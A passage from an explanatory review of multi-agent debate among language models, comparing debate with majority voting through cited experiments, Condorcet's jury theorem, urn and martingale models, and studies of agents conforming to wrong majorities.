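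The biography test involved no vote. Three AI judges checked claims against reference articles, and the samples were scored on the claims in all nine biographies together. This pooling accounts for part of the samples' ten-point lead over a single agent. Ferreira and colleagues consider the comparison with debate sound because they also pooled the debaters' three biographies. Debate improved on a single biography by only one point, compared with the eight that Du and colleagues had reported with ChatGPT.

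During the debates, agents moved from wrong to right in 7.6% of cases and from right to wrong in 4.0%. The debates therefore tracked the truth in the sense that matters for moral questions, but they still did no better than a vote. This is possible because an agent can improve by adopting the answer that most of the others already hold, which a vote would have picked anyway.

Ferreira and colleagues also found that their first results had understated debate's performance. Five of the reasoning models wrote so much that the debate transcripts filled their context windows, the limit on how much text a model can handle at once, and left no room for a final answer. The scoring program marked the empty answers as wrong. Debate had trailed voting by 1.8 points in a like-for-like comparison, but the gap shrank to 0.1 when they reran the affected debates with larger windows. Qwen3.5-27B's debate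 score on GPQA rose from 24% to 82%.

The opposite mistake then turned up on GPQA, where debate had seemed to lead by 3.2 points. The software had given eight reasoning models a tenth of their intended thinking budget. Independent samples often ran out of tokens mid-derivation, while debaters in later rounds could use one another's answers and finish early. With the full budget, debate trailed by 0.6 points, which is no real difference.

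Some problems of this kind may remain. On GSM8K, three Qwen 3.5 models scored 97% or 98% with debate and between 90% and 94% with voting. But voting also scored below a single agent, which rarely happens when voting is done properly. Errors of this size are larger than most reported differences between debate and voting, and they can favour either method.

The results are similar when comparisons match the amount of text generated instead of the number of responses. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi, 2026) capped every method at 960 generated tokens per question. It compared a single answer, a vote among three samples, and a two-agent debate in which a moderator gave the final answer. On MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts, debate beat voting with Llama 3.1 8B (43.7% to 40.3%) but lost with Ministral 3 8B (47.0%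 to 49.0%).

On GSM8K, Llama scored 60.7% with debate and 83.3% with voting. Ministral did better with debate than with voting, 79.3% to 74.7%, but its single answers scored 90.7%. Hu and colleagues suspect that the sampling settings hurt Ministral's arithmetic. Debate came first in only one case, on MuSiQue, where the typical debate used over 400 tokens and the typical vote no more than 117. But each debate turn was capped at 192 tokens or fewer, which may have hurt debate on the maths problems.

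Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own experiment counted every token, including those the agents read. Five copies of Llama 3.1 8B debated 250 MMLU-Pro questions for three rounds and scored 56.7%, using as many tokens as 22 independent samples. A vote among 16 samples scored 58.1%. Allowing for chance, debate could be anything from 6.5 points worse to 3.5 points better. In a control run, each agent read responses to a different question from its own, and accuracy was still 55.0%. For this model, at least, it made surprisingly little difference whether the responses were about the same question.

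### An audit of nine studies

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also collected the published results of nine studies, including those by Smit, Zhang and Choi and their colleagues. Together they cover 516 configurations of multi-agent systems, not all of them debates. He sorted the comparisons by their baseline: a single pass, independent samples, a baseline held to the same limit on some resource, or a curve showing accuracy at different budgets.

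Five of the studies compared the same multi-agent systems with both a single pass and independent samples, giving 318 pairs of results. The multi-agent system beat the single pass in 123 of them, but in 53 of those 123 it did not beat the independent samples. Most of those 53 leads over the single pass were small enough to be chance, and only about 15 exceeded two standard errors. Still, a reader who saw only the single-pass comparison would have counted all 123 as successes for collaboration.

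Across all comparisons with independent samples or a matched budget, the multi-agent systems scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average. They also scored lower on average within each of the eight studies that made such comparisons.

I would put more weight on the direction of this result than on its size.

The nine studies aren't a random sample of the literature, and six of them were designed to test whether multi-agent systems deserve their reputation. Zhang and colleagues supplied more than a third of the configurations, including the debates that lacked the step-by-step instruction, and excluding their study shrinks the deficit to 2.9 points. The comparisons that held some resource equal are the most relevant here. They showed a deficit of only 1.2 points, but they come from just two studies.

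### Results in debate's favour

Multi-agent systems were ahead on average in only one of the audit's four kinds of comparison, the accuracy curves. These come from a 2026 study by Wunderlich and colleagues, who measured accuracy at different compute budgets. At comparable budgets, the multi-agent systems scored 2.0 points higher on average. But this average covers only two configurations, and nobody matched the costs question by question, so Sajjadi Mohammadabadi classes both configurations as undetermined.

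The result seems to depend on the token budget. Among the audited results, multi-agent systems led by 7.7 points when each chain of reasoning was limited to 100 tokens, a limit few people would choose in practice. With 500 tokens or more, they trailed by between 1.2 and 3.5 points. A plausible reason is that 100 tokens is too few to finish a hard problem, so a second agent that can continue the work helps more.

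Ke and colleagues reported that a multi-agent system they designed beat their own baselines by 8.9 points, but in a later audit the same method was 2.4 points behind. Designers have more reason to tune their own system than the baselines, and because these methods are so sensitive to prompts, slightly more tuning on one side could produce much of such a lead.

Difficulty might also matter. *Revisiting Multi-Agent Debate as Test-Time Scaling* reports that in mathematics, debate has only a limited advantage over spending the same kind of effort on a single agent, but that it helps more when the problems are harder or the model is weaker. Ferreira and colleagues' results don't support the claim about harder problems. Debate's lead on GPQA, their hardest benchmark, came from the cut-off samples and disappeared when they fixed the budget. Both findings could be right, since one concerns mathematics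 and the other science questions.

A further defence is that researchers have mostly tested the wrong kind of debate. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a review of 141 studies, found that most use nearly the same design, in which every agent reads every other agent's full response and a vote settles the answer. Researchers had adopted this design by convention, without systematically comparing it with alternatives. In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025), Chen, Niu and colleagues argue that agents who aim for consensus discard useful disagreements too early. They propose a protocol that instead rewards informative and truthful messages, and it beat earlier debate protocols at tasks such as finding errors. That result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the protocol would beat a vote at equal cost. Debate is also more likely to beat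 a vote when the agents are different models or each hold different evidence than when they are copies of one model reading the same question.

### Reasoning models and the strongest models

Nearly all of these experiments used small or older models. That matters because a reasoning model working alone can already do some of what debate is supposed to make models do, such as checking its work and trying another approach.

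Tran and Kiela (2026) compared single agents with multi-agent systems on questions that require several steps of reasoning. They gave both the same number of thinking tokens, which a model spends on reasoning before it answers. This compares debate with one agent thinking for longer, rather than with a vote. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's reading of their tables, the multi-agent systems scored 0.7 points lower on average across 96 configurations and were ahead in 32. Half of the 96 were really a single agent refining its own answer in stages. Without those, the multi-agent systems were 0.2 points ahead on average, so the two approaches performed almost equally well.

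Ferreira and colleagues found similar results with reasoning models. They tested two distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, which are smaller models trained on the larger model's outputs. On CommonsenseQA, both scored 84% with debate, while voting among nine samples scored 89% for one and 90% for the other. On MMLU-Pro, debate and voting were within two points of each other for both models.

The leading models of late 2026 are much stronger than any of these. They get nearly everything right on standard benchmarks like GSM8K, which leaves few errors for debate or voting to fix, so we can no longer use these benchmarks to measure whether debate helps them. Even among Ferreira and colleagues' small models, 13 of 23 solved every arithmetic problem alone.

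A useful test would need many problems that these models still get wrong. If two methods each score around 80% and their errors are unrelated, a two-point difference needs about 3,200 questions to reach two standard errors. Using the same questions for both methods reduces that number, but the samples of 100 common in this literature are far too small to establish differences of the size these studies report.

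## Why does voting help, and why does discussion often add nothing?

In most of these experiments, a vote among independent answers beat a single answer, and discussion added little beyond the vote. The explanation for why voting helps dates from the eighteenth century. The explanations for why discussion adds little are recent and rely on simplified models of how agents respond to each other, so their value depends on how closely real agents resemble those models.

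### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet worked out how often a majority reaches the right verdict. Suppose there are two possible verdicts and an odd number $n$ of voters, each of whom independently picks the right one with probability $p$. The majority is then right with probability

$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}.$$

If five voters are each right 60% of the time, independently of one another, exactly three are right with probability 0.346, four with 0.259, and all five with 0.078, so the majority is right 68% of the time. Condorcet's *jury theorem* is that when each voter's chance of being right is above one half, the majority's chance rises as more voters join and approaches 1. With 101 voters who are each right 60% of the time, it is 98%. When each voter's chance is below one half, adding voters lowers the majority's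 chance. Five voters who are each right 40% of the time produce a right majority only 32% of the time, and a larger group does worse.

The gain comes from counting votes, without any voter learning anything. Suppose two voters join three others, and all five are independent and right 60% of the time. The newcomers change the result only if the first three split two to one and both newcomers side with the minority. They correct a wrong majority with probability 0.288 × 0.36 = 0.104 and overturn a right one with probability 0.432 × 0.16 = 0.069. This raises the majority's accuracy by 3.5 points, from 64.8% to 68.3%. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that each extra pair of voters helps if each voter's probability of being right is above one half and hurts if it is below.

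The theorem assumes that voters are competent, meaning that each is right more than half the time, and that their errors are independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that voters who never influence each other can still make the same mistakes because they share evidence, concepts or methods. We can restore independence by holding these shared causes fixed, but some combinations of causes will mislead most voters, and in those cases the competence condition fails.

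Language models have this problem because their chance of a right answer varies from question to question, even though separate samples are independent once the model, prompt and question are fixed. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time on half of its questions and 40% of the time on the other half, for an average of 60%. A vote among five samples is right 94% of the time on the first half and 32% on the second. That averages 63%, less than the 68% we would get if the model were right 60% of the time on every question. With 101 samples, the vote gets nearly all of the first half right and nearly all of the second half wrong, so its accuracy drops to about 51%. This may be part of the reason why Du and colleagues' vote did no better on MMLU with 50 responses than with six.

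### Voting with more than two answers

Multiple-choice questions usually have four or five options, and an arithmetic problem has endless possible wrong answers. List and Goodin (2001) extended the jury theorem to such cases in *Epistemic Democracy*. They proved that if voters are independent and each is more likely to choose the right option than any particular wrong one, the right option is the most likely winner, and its chance of winning approaches 1 as the number of voters grows. This holds even if each voter chooses the right option less than half the time.

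Adding voters improves the vote more slowly when one wrong answer is nearly as popular as the right one. Suppose voters choose the right option 40% of the time and three wrong options 30%, 20% and 10% of the time. In List and Goodin's calculations, the right option wins outright 51% of the time with 11 voters and 87% with 101. If there are only two wrong options, chosen 35% and 25% of the time, the right option wins 41% of the time with 11 voters, barely above the 40% for a single voter, and 69% with 101. This supports Wang and colleagues' conjecture about self-consistency, since voting works best when wrong answers are scattered.

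Choi and colleagues prove a similar result for a group of $N$ agents choosing among $K$ answers. Let $\Delta$ be the probability that an agent first gives the right answer minus the probability that it gives the most popular wrong one. If $\Delta$ is positive and $N > K/\Delta^2$, the chance that the vote goes wrong is at most

$$e^{-(\Delta\sqrt{N/K}\,-\,1)^2}.$$

This theorem predicts the direction of the effect better than its size. With four options and a lead of 10 percentage points for the right answer, it applies only to groups of more than 400. For a group of five, the lead would have to be more than 89 points, which leaves almost no room for voting to improve accuracy. A second bound applies to groups of any size if each agent is right more than half the time. But for five voters who are each right 60% of the time, it guarantees only a 10% chance that the majority is right, when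 the actual chance is 68%.

Voting amplifies whichever answer the model is most likely to give at the start, whether or not it is correct. If that answer is wrong, a larger vote will select it more reliably.

### Discussion as an urn

To explain why discussion adds so little, Choi and colleagues represent an agent's belief as a list of counts, one for each possible answer. An agent with counts (3, 2) gives the first answer with probability 3/5 and the second with probability 2/5. More exactly, the counts define a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to represent uncertainty about probabilities. The agent draws a set of probabilities from this distribution, then uses them to draw its answer. Averaged over both draws, an agent with counts $\alpha^{(1)}, \ldots, \alpha^{(K)}$ gives answer $k$ with probability $\alpha^{(k)} / \sum_j \alpha^{(j)}$.

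In each round, the agent reads its peers' latest answers and its own, and adds one to an answer's count each time it sees that answer. The process resembles Pólya's urn, in which someone draws a coloured ball, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats.

On average, this process leaves the agent's belief in the right answer unchanged. The proof takes four steps:

1. Let $a$ be the agent's count for the right answer and $A$ its total count. Its belief in the right answer is $p = a/A$.
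2. The agent reads $n$ answers. If the agents who wrote them also have belief $p$ on average, the expected number of right answers among them is $np$.
3. The agent adds these answers to its counts, so its expected new belief is $(a + np)/(A + n)$.
4. Since $a = pA$, this equals $(pA + np)/(A + n) = p$.

A *martingale* is a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value. A gambler's money in a fair game is an example, because each bet can raise or lower it but the expected change is zero.

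Take five identical agents with counts (3, 2), where the first answer is right. Each begins with a belief of 0.6 and reads all five answers. These are the possible results of one round:

| Right answers among the five | Probability | New counts | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.8% | (8, 2) | 0.8 |
| 4 | 25.9% | (7, 3) | 0.7 |
| 3 | 34.6% | (6, 4) | 0.6 |
| 2 | 23.0% | (5, 5) | 0.5 |
| 1 | 7.7% | (4, 6) | 0.4 |
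| 0 | 1.0% | (3, 7) | 0.3 |

One debate may raise the belief to 0.8 and another may lower it to 0.4, but the average, weighted by probability, is still 0.6.

The theorem is about a single agent's belief, while a debate usually ends in a vote. In this example, a vote before the discussion is right 68.3% of the time. After one round, all five agents hold the same new belief from the table. If that belief is 0.8, a vote is right 94% of the time, and if it is 0.4, 32%. Averaged over the table, the vote after the discussion is right 66.7% of the time. Each agent is on average as accurate as before, but the vote is slightly less accurate because all five updated on the same lucky or unlucky set of answers.

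Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves a starker version for agents that only copy. In each round, every agent has a fixed probability of copying another agent chosen at random, and otherwise keeps its answer. The expected number of agents with the right answer stays the same, but the answers become correlated until everyone agrees. The chance that they agree on the right answer equals the accuracy of one agent at the start. If each agent starts out right 60% of the time and a vote at that point would be right 68% of the time, copying lowers the group's accuracy to 60%.

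We can calculate how quickly copying makes answers less independent. If $K$ answers have pairwise correlation $\rho$, their average varies as much as the average of $K/(1 + (K-1)\rho)$ independent answers. When five agents each copy with probability one half, their answers are equivalent to about three independent ones after one exchange and about one and a half after five. Choi and colleagues' experiments point in the same direction. Votes were on average about three points less accurate after two exchanges than before any discussion, though nobody has fitted the copying model to those data.

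### When the balance breaks

The martingale result requires each agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents it reads, including itself. Identical agents who all read each other meet this condition, because they start with the same counts and then add the same answers. The condition can fail if agents read only their neighbours. Suppose three agents sit in a line, each with counts (1, 1), and only the agent at one end answers correctly. After one round their beliefs are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.25. The middle agent reads all three, whose beliefs average 0.38, so its own belief of 0.4 will tend to fall slightly.

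The condition also fails when agents differ in ability. If one agent has counts (9, 1) and another has (5, 5), their beliefs in the right answer are 0.9 and 0.5. After each reads both answers, their expected beliefs are 0.87 and 0.53, so the average is still 0.7. If the stronger agent instead has counts (36, 4), it holds the same initial belief more firmly. Its expected belief falls only to 0.89, while the weaker agent's still rises to 0.53, so the average rises to 0.71. In this model, discussion can improve accuracy if the agents who are more likely to be right also change their beliefs less easily.

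*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) also concludes that belief in the right answer tends to rise if agents give more weight to confident answers and confidence goes with correctness. In the same analysis, starting with more varied answers can raise the group's initial chance of success, but discussion still adds nothing on average.

### Do real debates behave like the urn?

Choi and colleagues tested the prediction by tracking the average accuracy of five Qwen2.5-7B agents over five rounds. They describe the results as essentially flat, which is fair for four of the seven benchmarks. On HellaSwag, for example, accuracy went from 79.0% to 78.7%. But accuracy fell from 49.4% to 40.5% on formal logic, and by four or five points on arithmetic and GSM8K.

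The tracking may also have started too late. Elsewhere in the paper, round one comes after the agents first exchange answers. If the same numbering applies here, these figures miss any change between the agents' independent answers and their first revisions. In a separate measurement, single agents averaged 81.4% on arithmetic and 87.1% on GSM8K, while the tracked agents began at 54.0% and 77.4%. On the other five benchmarks, the two figures are within two points. If the first exchange caused the gaps, it lowered accuracy on the two maths tasks far more than a martingale would predict. The gaps might also come from differences between runs.

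A more direct test supports the theory. On formal logic, Choi and colleagues recorded the agents' accuracy after one round, then ran the next round five times from that point. They did this for three rounds with each of two models. The average accuracy across the five runs was always within 2.3 points of the starting value. These agents could see only some of their peers, and the theorem doesn't guarantee a martingale in that case, so the theorem's result may hold approximately beyond its strict conditions.

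The urn model's main idealisation is that agents count answers without weighing the reasons for them, so a careful derivation counts the same as a careless guess. Real agents sometimes do better. Du and colleagues' debaters were less accurate when they couldn't see each other's reasoning, and three of them once agreed on a correct sum that none had proposed at first. That would rarely happen in an urn that mostly reinforces answers already given.

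The update that Choi and colleagues call Bayesian is unusual because each agent treats its peers' answers as if they were samples of its own leaning, when it could treat them as evidence about which answer is true. Suppose an agent has no opinion on a question with two options but knows that each of five independent peers is right 60% of the time. If four of them choose A and one chooses B, the odds in favour of A are $(0.6/0.4)^3$, or about 3.4 to 1, which makes A 77% likely. An agent that reasoned like this would follow the majority and be right 68% of the time. Discussion would therefore raise each agent's accuracy from 60% to 68%, but a vote without discussion would also be right 68% of the time, so discussion can help every agent and still add nothing to a vote.

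*Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) adds reasons to the model through a private critique, the agent's own judgment of the arguments it has read. Suppose the agent with counts (3, 2) reads five answers and adds two further counts for its critique. If 80% of that added weight goes to the right answer, the expected belief becomes (3 + 3 + 1.6)/12, or 0.63. If only 40% does, the expected belief falls to 0.57. Whether discussion helps then depends on whether agents tend to judge arguments correctly, which only experiments can establish.

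*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts the martingale proof with a 2025 proof by a different Hu and colleagues, which makes the more optimistic assumption that agents infer the hidden concepts behind a question. Under certain conditions, debate between these agents is more likely to be right than their initial vote. The two proofs don't contradict each other, because they describe agents that learn from each other in different ways.

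The urn model also fits open-ended writing less well. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) notes that creative tasks have no fixed list of answers to count and that the quality of responses varies by degree, so the martingale property may not hold. Choi and colleagues suggest counting groups of similar responses instead. When they had agents summarise 30 news articles, the quality scores changed little between rounds, though the sample was small. A moral debate may involve both kinds of task if agents pick a verdict from a list and write out their reasons.

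### A model with gains and losses

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi offers a different model, in which discussion can systematically raise or lower accuracy. In each round, a wrong agent becomes right with probability $a$, the correction rate, and a right agent becomes wrong with probability $b$, the subversion rate. If a share $p_t$ of the agents is right in one round, the expected share in the next is

$$p_{t+1} = p_t(1-b) + (1-p_t)a.$$

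The share stops changing when gains equal losses, at

$$p^* = \frac{a}{a+b}.$$

If $a$ and $b$ stay constant and their sum is between 0 and 1, accuracy moves towards $p^*$ from any starting point, and each round multiplies the remaining distance by $1-a-b$.

With $a = 0.3$ and $b = 0.1$, the limit is 0.3/0.4, or 75%. The table shows what happens to two groups with these rates:

| Accuracy at the start | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 3 rounds | Limit |
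|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 66.0% | 69.6% | 71.8% | 75% |
| 85% | 81.0% | 78.6% | 77.2% | 75% |

The second group gets worse even though wrong agents are three times as likely as right ones to change their answers. Out of 100 agents, 4.5 of the 15 wrong ones become right, while 8.5 of the 85 right ones become wrong. So debate with the same rates of correction and subversion is truth-tracking for the less accurate group but not for the more accurate one. This could help explain why discussion sometimes hurts most on tasks that agents already do well, such as Choi and colleagues' arithmetic problems.

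The rates at which wrong answers become right and right answers become wrong are hard to interpret, because agents can change their answers without influencing each other. Suppose agents ignore their peers and answer afresh each round. On half the questions they are right 90% of the time, and on the other half 30%. Their overall accuracy stays at 60%, but 37.5% of wrong answers become right in the next round, and only 25% of right answers become wrong. The transcripts would seem to show discussion correcting errors, even though the agents ignored each other. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi therefore recommends comparing the rates with those of agents who answer repeatedly without communicating.

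Constant switching rates are also a simplification, since an agent is probably more likely to change its answer when most of its peers disagree. The table compares three possibilities. In the last two, the chance of switching depends on how many peers hold the other answer. The symbol $p$ is the share of agents who are right.

| Influence of peers | Chance of correction | Chance of subversion | Expected change in $p$ |
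|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | $a$ | $b$ | $a(1-p) - bp$ |
| Proportional to their number | $ap$ | $b(1-p)$ | $(a-b)p(1-p)$ |
| Stronger for large majorities | $ap^2$ | $b(1-p)^2$ | $p(1-p)[ap - b(1-p)]$ |

If $a = b$, proportional influence leaves expected accuracy unchanged, as in the urn. If large majorities have extra influence instead, accuracy rises on questions that most agents initially got right and falls on the others. The agents are then taking a majority vote over several rounds, so counting their first answers would give much the same result with less compute.

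### Can agents with the same evidence learn from each other?

In the standard protocol, every agent reads the same question. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that talking cannot give such agents any new information about the answer. Let $Y$ be the right answer, $X_{\text{shared}}$ the text that everyone reads, $X_1, \ldots, X_K$ any evidence that individual agents hold privately, and $H$ the full transcript of their debate. The quantity $I(Y; Z \mid X)$, called conditional mutual information, measures how much $Z$ reveals about $Y$ to someone who already knows $X$. The result is that

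$$\text{if } I(Y; X_1, \ldots, X_K \mid X_{\text{shared}}) = 0, \text{ then } I(Y; H \mid X_{\text{shared}}) = 0.$$

The proof relies on the fact that agents produce the transcript using only the shared text, their private evidence and random choices unrelated to the answer. If the private evidence adds no information about the answer to the shared text, the transcript can't either, because processing evidence can't create information that the evidence didn't contain. In that case, an ideal reasoner that had read the question would learn nothing more about the answer from reading the debate.

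The condition applies to the agents' combined private evidence. Suppose three agents each see a different coin flip, and the question is whether the number of heads is odd. Knowing one or two flips gives no information about the answer, but knowing all three settles it. These agents could learn from talking if they reported their flips accurately and combined the reports correctly. The result also assumes that agents get no new information from outside the debate, for example by running a program or looking up a fact.

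Real models are far from ideal reasoners. The treasure-chest problem contains everything needed to work out that there are 595 gems, yet one agent first answered 225. That agent needed more or better calculation, which it could get by reading a peer's working, thinking for longer or drawing more samples. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out gains from debate, and it doesn't show whether debate or voting makes better use of the same compute. But it means that any gain among agents with the same evidence must come from computation. That fits Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiment in which agents who read responses to unrelated questions did almost as well as agents in a normal debate.

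### Protecting the right answers

If discussion fails because subversions cancel out corrections, preventing subversions should help. Choi and colleagues tested two rules that use the majority's answer as a stand-in for the right one. Under the *conformist* rule, an agent keeps its answer if it matches the previous round's majority. Under the *follower* rule, an agent adopts the previous round's majority answer with 30% probability and otherwise answers again. A third variant, the *oracle*, checks answers against the answer key. Once an agent gives the right answer in a debate round, the program keeps that answer fixed for the rest of the debate.

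These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B after five rounds in which every agent could see all the others. The mean covers all seven benchmarks.

| Accuracy (%) | Vote, no debate | Ordinary debate | Conformist | Follower | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 99.0 | 67.0 | 89.0 | 90.0 | 94.0 |
| GSM8K | 94.0 | 83.3 | 91.3 | 91.3 | 96.7 |
| Formal logic | 54.0 | 50.0 | 50.8 | 54.0 | 68.3 |
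| HH-RLHF | 48.7 | 50.7 | 49.7 | 49.7 | 59.7 |
| Mean | 76.9 | 70.8 | 75.2 | 75.8 | 82.9 |

(For ordinary debate on formal logic, Choi and colleagues print 47.6% in their main results and 50.0% here.)

The conformist and follower rules recover most of the accuracy that ordinary debate lost, but on average they don't beat voting without debate. We would expect this, because both rules pull agents towards the majority's answer, which the vote would have chosen anyway.

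The oracle beats the vote by six points on average and by 14 on formal logic. In the correction and subversion model, freezing right answers sets $b$ to zero, so $p^* = a/(a+0) = 1$ and the agents' accuracy can only rise. However, the oracle doesn't beat the vote on arithmetic. Even when right answers are frozen, the vote can go wrong, because two right answers beat three different wrong ones but lose if the three wrong agents come to agree. Some right answers may also have been lost in the first exchange, if freezing began only after it.

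Some of the oracle's gain may be luck. Each round gives a wrong agent another chance to guess, and the program keeps every guess that happens to be right. On a question with two options, an agent guessing at random has about a 98% chance of being right at least once in six attempts. Choi and colleagues didn't test the oracle on agents who answered repeatedly without reading each other, so we can't tell how much the discussion contributed. They present the result as an upper bound on what a debate could gain by favouring right answers. The program has to know which answers are right, so the oracle works only on questions that have an answer key.

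## How do debating models come to agree on a wrong answer?

A rule that pulls agents towards the majority's answer does so whether that answer is right or wrong, and ordinary debates often work as if they had such a rule. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) looked at questions on which three agents began with a two-to-one split and ended in consensus. On 73–83% of these questions, depending on the model, the agents settled on the initial majority's answer, which was sometimes wrong.

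We can't tell from that figure why the third agent changed its answer. It may have switched because the other two disagreed with it, or it may have changed its answer on a second attempt even without them. The three may also share a bias towards the same mistake, which discussion strengthens. Researchers have tested these explanations separately and found some evidence for each.

### Giving in to the majority

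Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, put models of very different ability in the same debate. They built teams of three from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, which scored 83%, 56% and 34% on MMLU when working alone. The teams answered 100 questions from each of three benchmarks, in five runs, and voted before and after two rounds of debate. The table shows seven of the ten teams.

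| Team (accuracy before → after debate, %) | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT | 75.6 → 74.8 | 81.4 → 82.2 | 94.0 → 94.4 |
| Three Llama | 63.0 → 58.6 | 61.6 → 57.8 | 87.6 → 84.2 |
| Three Mistral | 44.4 → 39.4 | 33.6 → 24.4 | 43.6 → 46.4 |
| Two GPT, one Mistral | 74.6 → 72.4 | 82.8 → 80.8 | 93.4 → 93.0 |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2 → 50.2 | 51.8 → 43.6 | 82.6 → 75.8 |
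| One GPT, two Llama | 66.2 → 64.4 | 65.0 → 68.0 | 88.4 → 92.8 |
| One of each | 66.6 → 65.4 | 57.8 → 63.4 | 86.8 → 90.2 |

Debate lowered accuracy for all ten teams on CommonsenseQA, for seven on MMLU and for four on GSM8K. Many of the changes are no bigger than their standard errors, so one team's result on one benchmark means little. But the team of two Llamas and one Mistral lost seven or eight points on every benchmark and ended below a single Llama each time. The two Llamas could have outvoted the weaker Mistral, but debating with it still lowered their accuracy. Three Mistral agents ended at 24% on MMLU, about what guessing among four options would give.

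More agents changed from a right answer to a wrong one during these debates than from wrong to right. Ferreira and colleagues later found the opposite. Which change is more common depends partly on how often a team is right before the debate starts.

Agents were most likely to drop a right answer when no other agent shared it. This looks like social pressure, though switching is sometimes reasonable, since a majority of independent and competent peers is usually right. But an agent can't distinguish between peers who agree because they are right and peers who agree because they make the same mistakes.

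Wynn and colleagues tried to reduce the pressure to agree by telling agents that they would receive a payoff for each right answer and should maximise it. This didn't noticeably reduce the switches from right to wrong answers, and in many cases it increased them.

*Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) studies majorities more closely, using logic puzzles. Each character in a puzzle is a knight (always truthful), a knave (always lying) or a spy (free to do either), and the agents have to work out everyone's role from what the characters say. Each agent first proposes a full solution alone. The agents then discuss the characters one at a time and revise their view of each, so the researchers could see which agents held which view before and after every discussion.

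Agents that shared a wrong answer with most of their group at the start rarely corrected it. Gemini 2.5 Flash ended up right in 34% of such cases, GPT-5 mini in 30%, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in 4% in one of its teams. By comparison, agents that started in a right majority ended up right more than 97% of the time. Of all the changes that Wu and colleagues tracked, switches from a wrong majority to the right answer had the strongest association with getting the puzzle right.

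Debate helped overall in this study. The share of four-character puzzles the group solved completely rose from 17% to 69%, and the share of eight-character puzzles rose from 3% to 36%. Some of this gain may have come from going through the characters one by one, which an agent could also do alone, but Wu and colleagues didn't test that.

Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, separated conformity from the changes of answer that agents make on their own. They used 1,040 MMLU-Pro questions on which five copies of GPT-4o disagreed. Each agent reconsidered its first answer under three separate conditions: alone, after seeing the others' answers, and after seeing their answers and reasoning.

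Agents changed 37% of their answers when working alone. Of the answers they kept, they swapped 29% for a peer's after seeing only the answers without any arguments, so persuasion by argument can't explain these switches.

Of these 960 swaps, 349 corrected a mistake, 295 replaced a right answer with a wrong one, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another. Conformity therefore did slightly more good than harm here, and its effect depended on what the peers believed. In a further test, Hao and colleagues chose the four peers' answers themselves:

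| Peers with the right answer | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's accuracy afterwards | 5.6% | 14.0% | 61.2% | 89.2% |

Having one correct peer among four made little difference. Most of the improvement came when the right answer had at least as many supporters as the alternative.

Agents can be misled even when they read a peer's reasoning, because a wrong answer can come with a plausible argument. Hao and colleagues showed agents one peer's wrong answer in 500 cases, chosen because GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead on them. GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer 64% of the time when it came alone and 87% of the time when it came with a plausible but mistaken explanation. On the same cases, adoption rose from 20% to 37% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 23% to 54% for Qwen3-Plus. Explanations had helped Du and colleagues' debaters, so they can spread insights as well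 as errors.

An agent that gives in to its peers may change its written answer more than what it has worked out. *Silent Dissent* (2026) adapted the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments, in which actors unanimously gave a wrong answer in front of one real participant. In its version, scripted peers all gave a language model the same wrong answer to a question that depends on an intermediate fact. For example, a model must identify a novel's author before it can say where the author was born.

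The researchers then examined the internal activity of four models. In all four, agents that had adopted the majority's answer often still represented the intermediate fact behind their own original answer, even when the experimenters had hidden that answer from them. This suggests that a unanimous transcript can overstate how much the agents agree. It doesn't establish that they privately believed their original answer, because they also represented the fact behind the majority's answer, and strengthening the representation of the original fact brought back the original answer in only two of the four models.

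### More agreement without more accuracy

Discussion can also raise agreement without improving accuracy any more than a second attempt alone would. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) tested this in *The Cost of Consensus* with teams of ten identical agents over three rounds. They used three small models and two difficult benchmarks. GSM-Hard has school word problems with large, unusual numbers. MMLU-Hard is a selection of MMLU questions on subjects such as college physics, formal logic and accounting.

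In the debates, each agent read the answers, stated confidence and shortened reasoning of all nine peers before revising. Two control groups also revised their answers twice and voted at the end:

- In isolated self-correction, each agent saw only its own previous answer.
- In the unrelated-rationale control, each agent received its peers' reasoning about entirely different problems.

The self-correction group shows what agents gain from further attempts. The unrelated rationales show the effect of also filling the prompt with other agents' text that isn't about the question. If discussion works because agents learn from each other's reasoning about the problem, debate should beat both.

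| Accuracy (%) | One answer | Debate | Unrelated rationales | Self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6 | 58.8 | 63.2 | 61.0 |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral 3 8B | 24.7 | 20.7 | 31.3 | 48.3 |
| GSM-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B | 19.7 | 39.3 | 40.3 | 41.0 |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3 | 60.7 | 65.0 | 66.7 |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral 3 8B | 53.7 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B | 46.0 | 45.0 | 43.7 | 47.7 |

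Self-correction scored higher than debate in all six comparisons and used between a third and a half as many tokens. On GSM-Hard, debate raised Qwen's score by 33 points over a single answer, but agents working alone raised it by 35.

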